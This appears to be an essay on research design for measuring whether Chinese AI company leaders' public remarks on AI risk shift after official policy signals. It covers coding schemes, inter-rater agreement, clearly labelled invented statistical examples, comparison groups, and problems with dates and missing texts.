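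The score rose unevenly, so the increase doesn't show a steady change in the political climate. In 2005 alone, when mass demonstrations against Japan took place, the score jumped by 0.288, about four-fifths as much as the whole increase over two decades. The measured change can therefore depend heavily on which years are chosen as the first and last. Annual reports are also too infrequent to show whether companies reacted to a particular speech.

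Yue and colleagues found no evidence that companies dependent on government subsidies used more nationalist language, but companies with more individual investors and less income from abroad did. They conclude that companies were mainly trying to appeal to customers and investors at home, though they stress that their evidence is only correlational. AI executives who repeat official phrases may likewise be trying to appeal to shareholders.

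Their method would work less well for AI risk. A word list cannot show whether *anquan* refers to censorship or to dangerous AI, or which of its two meanings "controllable" has. Annual reports also contain little about what a founder thinks. And the sample covers companies listed on mainland exchanges. In 2020 these included iFlytek and 360 but not Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or any of the start-ups.

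Bloomberg's *Chinese firms rush to embrace 'common prosperity' slogan* (2021) uses a much simpler method, counting companies that repeated Xi's name for his campaign against inequality. In the last two weeks of August 2021, at least 73 listed companies used the phrase in statements to shareholders. Despite the headline, that was less than 2 percent of more than 4,000 firms. If AI leaders repeated a slogan at the same rate, there would be about a three in four chance that none of fifteen leaders used it. The real rate is probably higher for famous technology companies, since Meituan was one of the 73, but a handful of leaders is still a small sample for detecting whether they repeat official slogans.

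Studies of company disclosure have better ways of separating a signal's effect from everything else that happened at the time. *Information Disclosure Mandates in Authoritarian Regimes* compares how much environmental information Chinese companies published before and after official signals, and examines whether political connections changed the response. The researchers expected well-connected firms to disclose less beforehand and respond more strongly afterwards. VoxChina's *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* describes a study of a 2016 rule on reporting help for the poor, which the securities regulator did not apply in the same way to all listed companies.

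AI signals rarely divide companies into those that received them and those that did not, because everyone can read a Politburo summary on the same day. The Interim Measures may come closest to creating such a division. Companies with public chatbots had to file under them, while companies that sold models only to other businesses often did not. That difference could help test the effect of the 2023 rules, but not the effect of Xi's speeches.

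### Building the study

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) offer a method that could be used to classify executives' statements. They collected 318 Swedish opinion pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics sorted these into 32 that discussed no risk, 31 on short-term risk and 11 on long-term risk. Because the study kept the pieces that discussed no risk, it could compare groups of writers. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none.

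A study of Chinese executives could begin with the fifteen leaders who usually speak for thirteen large AI companies, from Eddie Wu of Alibaba to Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan. The researcher should fix the list before reading any of their statements and keep people on it even if they stop speaking publicly. Employees such as Chen Deli and Yao Shunyu should go on a separate list. Otherwise, a company could seem to become franker just because an employee began to speak in place of the founder.

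The next step is to collect everything these leaders said in public during the period, in speeches, interviews, letters to shareholders and signed statements. The collection should include product launches, even though most will not mention risk. Each occasion should count as one statement, even if thirty websites reprint a speech or a founder mentions risk five times in an interview.

Two people who read Chinese would then sort every statement into the four kinds of risk language or a fifth group for no risk. They should work separately and without seeing the speaker's name or the date, since a reader who knows that Xi has just spoken may be more likely to think an executive is echoing him. Bruinsma and colleagues removed the authors' names before coding and counted a risk only if it was part of a piece's main argument. That rule suits opinion pieces, but executives often mention danger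 in only a sentence or two, so coders should record passing mentions and main arguments separately.

The remarks that Concordia AI reports from four chief executives at the June 2024 conference in Beijing show where readers might disagree:

| Speaker | Remark | Likely kind | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Baichuan | AGI could cause human extinction, like nuclear bombs | 4, loss of control or extinction | Little |
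| Head of Moonshot AI | A model might have its own intentions | 4 | He may not have presented this as a danger |
| Head of Zhipu | The company joined the Seoul commitments | None | The commitments are about severe risks, but he may not have named one |
| Head of ModelBest | Models could cause safety or security problems when they reach robots and users | 2, present harms | A robot that nobody can stop would belong in 4 |

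A study should publish a score for how well the two readers agreed. Simple percentages are misleading here because most statements contain no grave warning. Suppose each reader marks 21 of 270 statements as grave, and they agree on 14 of those. They then agree on 95 percent of all statements, mostly because both leave out the same harmless ones. Cohen's kappa, a standard score, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

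κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce 86 percent agreement in this case, so kappa is about 0.64. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8, so the readers would need clearer rules. Bruinsma and colleagues divided the texts among their three readers and published no agreement score, so it is hard to know how much their results depended on who read which texts. They also briefly tried a language model and found its risk labels unreliable. Today's models may do better, but researchers would still have to check them against human readers.

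The researcher should choose the signal dates before looking at the results. With half a dozen candidates between 2023 and 2025, one is quite likely to come just before a rise by chance. The Politburo session of 25 April 2025 would be a reasonable main date, because it was the first time in the period that Xi himself warned the leadership about AI at length. The main result would be the share of statements about severe misuse or loss of control before and after that date. The share should also be reported separately for each of the two, since companies in 2026 responded to one much more than the other.

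### Whom to compare them with

Foreign executives saw the same new models and attended the same summits as Chinese executives, but they did not have to please the Chinese Communist Party. If their language changed as much as that of Chinese executives, Chinese policy signals were probably not the reason.

American executives are an imperfect comparison group because they face political pressures of their own. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Altman urged the US Senate in 2023 to require licences for AI, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". The baseline also depends on which companies are included, because Anthropic's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and Meta's rarely do.

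Chinese academics share the executives' language and political system, but usually have no products to sell. Some of them discussed severe risks long before the signals. According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI in 2021, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. But academics also hear the Party's signals. If a signal encouraged both groups equally, subtracting the academics' change from the executives' would hide its effect. Both comparisons are therefore worth using and reporting separately.

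### An invented example

In an invented example, 6 of 120 statements before the signal were about severe misuse or loss of control, compared with 15 of 150 afterwards. The share doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

To see how much of this could be luck, one calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 120 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 150) ≈ 0.032

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 6 points either way, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −1 to 11 points. The data are consistent with a large increase or with no increase.

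If the share among foreign executives rose by 4 points in the same months, a Chinese signal might explain only the remaining 1 point. The foreign figure is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty. If it were as uncertain as the Chinese figure, the interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 10 points.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats every statement as independent. A founder who gives ten interviews tends to repeat himself, so the tenth adds much less information than the first. Suppose fifteen leaders each made eight statements before the signal and ten after it, and that statements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 120 statements before the signal then carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the 150 after it about as much as 54.

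| Calculation | Increase | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement independent | 5 points | −1 to 11 |
| After subtracting the foreign increase | 1 point | −8 to 10 |
| Allowing for repeated speakers, without the foreign comparison | 5 points | −5 to 15 |

One leader who speaks often could even produce the whole result. If the head of a security company made 20 of the later statements, nine of them grave, and none of the earlier ones, only 6 of the other leaders' 130 later statements would be grave, a slightly lower share than before. The Swedish study has a similar problem, because one mathematician wrote four of its 11 pieces on long-term risk. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each leader's later statements with that leader's earlier ones, giving each leader equal weight, and checking whether the result holds when they leave out any one person.

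A researcher would need about 430 independent statements in each period, or 29 from each of the fifteen leaders, to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. But Liang Wenfeng gave only two interviews before 2025. Including more companies would help, though it would add people with less influence.

### Problems with the dates

Signals often come too close together for a researcher to separate their effects. In 2024 the Shanghai Declaration, the plenum decision and TC260's framework all came out within about ten weeks. An executive who spoke that October could have been responding to any of them, so it would be more honest to treat the whole summer as one signal. The researcher could also repeat the calculation for dates when nothing important happened. If a 5-point increase often appears around those dates too, the increase around the real signal is weak evidence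 that executives were responding to it.

When a signal leaks, companies can respond before it is official or very soon after. Verdict reported that in 2021 Tencent promised 50 billion yuan for "common prosperity" one day after a speech by Xi. Planning a promise of that size presumably takes more than a day, so Tencent may have known in advance. A study could exclude the three months before a signal and compare the period before that gap with the period after the signal. This discards data, and it will not help if companies knew more than three months ahead.

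Some companies help write the signals, as some did with TC260's framework. Researchers can use the lists of drafters to analyse these companies separately. If companies that had no part in the drafting changed their language only after publication, that would be better evidence of a response than the same change among the drafters.

### Problems with the texts

Deleted texts could reverse the result. In the invented example, if ten statements from the earlier period had disappeared from the internet and all ten were grave, the true share before the signal would be 16 of 130, or 12 percent, and the increase would become a decrease. That is an extreme assumption, but censors and company press offices have more reason to remove a frightening remark than a routine one. Researchers can best avoid this problem by saving every text on the day it appears. For past years, they can look for archived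 copies and for quotations in newsletters, then report how many texts are missing.

Translation adds errors, especially with *anquan*, and translators sometimes cut remarks about risk along with other material, as may have happened with the AGI-Next summit. Readers should therefore work from the Chinese originals. They also need a category for statements too vague to classify.

Companies also change during the study. A start-up that becomes a large company usually announces more products, which lowers the share of its statements that are about danger even if its founder is as worried as before. It may also gain shareholders, lawyers and a press office, which could make the founder speak more carefully. Comparing similar occasions from year to year, such as keynotes with keynotes, deals with the increase in product announcements but not with the founder's added caution.

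Fame can lead founders to talk more about AI risk, because journalists ask famous founders about the fate of humanity and unknown ones about their products. Each record should therefore note whether the leader raised the risk unprompted. Yang Zhilin talked about AI safety in February 2024 because an interviewer asked, while Chen Deli brought up long-term risks himself.

Fame can also keep executives from speaking publicly. The Future of Life Institute, citing Reuters, says that Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. If so, Liang's lack of interviews is partly a result of official policy, and a study of existing statements alone would miss that effect. Studies should therefore report both how often each leader spoke in public and what share of their statements were about danger.

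### Repeating a phrase or saying something new

An executive who repeats the leadership's words has followed a signal, but he may be no freer to say what he thinks. Logogram points out that a prominent Chinese expert may sometimes act as a mouthpiece, repeating a message whether or not he agrees with it. Repeating official language and speaking more freely therefore need separate tests.

To find echoes, a researcher can list the unusual phrases in an official text on the day it appears. Xi's rare word 前所未遇 from April 2025 would be on the list, but older phrases such as "safe, reliable and controllable" would not. The researcher then checks whether company leaders use the listed phrases more often in the three months after the text appears than in the three months before. Speeches by the provincial leaders who, according to Lingua Sinica, declared their support after the April session would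 be a useful check on the method. A researcher who finds no echoes in those speeches is unlikely to find them in an executive's.

To find new ideas, the two readers could remove the official phrases from a statement and check whether the rest names a danger, explains how it might come about, or proposes a measure that no earlier official text contains. They could also note whether the remark might harm the speaker's company. For example, a founder who says that his own model helped testers write malware reveals more than one who calls for responsible development.

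Under this test, Chen Deli's forecast about jobs would count as partly new, because he went beyond TC260 by asking companies to warn the public. The readers would need a complete collection of earlier official texts to make such judgements, and they would probably agree with each other less often than on the four kinds of risk language.

If signals mainly produce obedience, echoes should increase but new ideas should not. If signals make leaders feel freer to speak, new ideas should increase too, perhaps after a delay while leaders see that the first person to speak wasn't punished. An increase in new ideas alone would be harder to interpret, because stronger models or a foreign summit could also cause it.

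### What the dated record can show without such a study

Dates can rule out some causes. Robin Li warned about losing control of AI in May 2023, so he cannot have been responding to the Third Plenum. Dated statements can also show that a topic could be raised at the time. Wang Xiaochuan's remark about nuclear bombs shows that at least one founder was willing to mention extinction to a Chinese audience in 2024.

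We cannot tell from the record how common remarks about AI risk were, because nobody has counted the speeches without them. The lack of a recorded remark is also weak evidence that a leader said nothing, since a remark at a small event may have left no trace. And when a leader spoke soon after a signal, we cannot tell from the dates alone whether he would have said the same thing without it.
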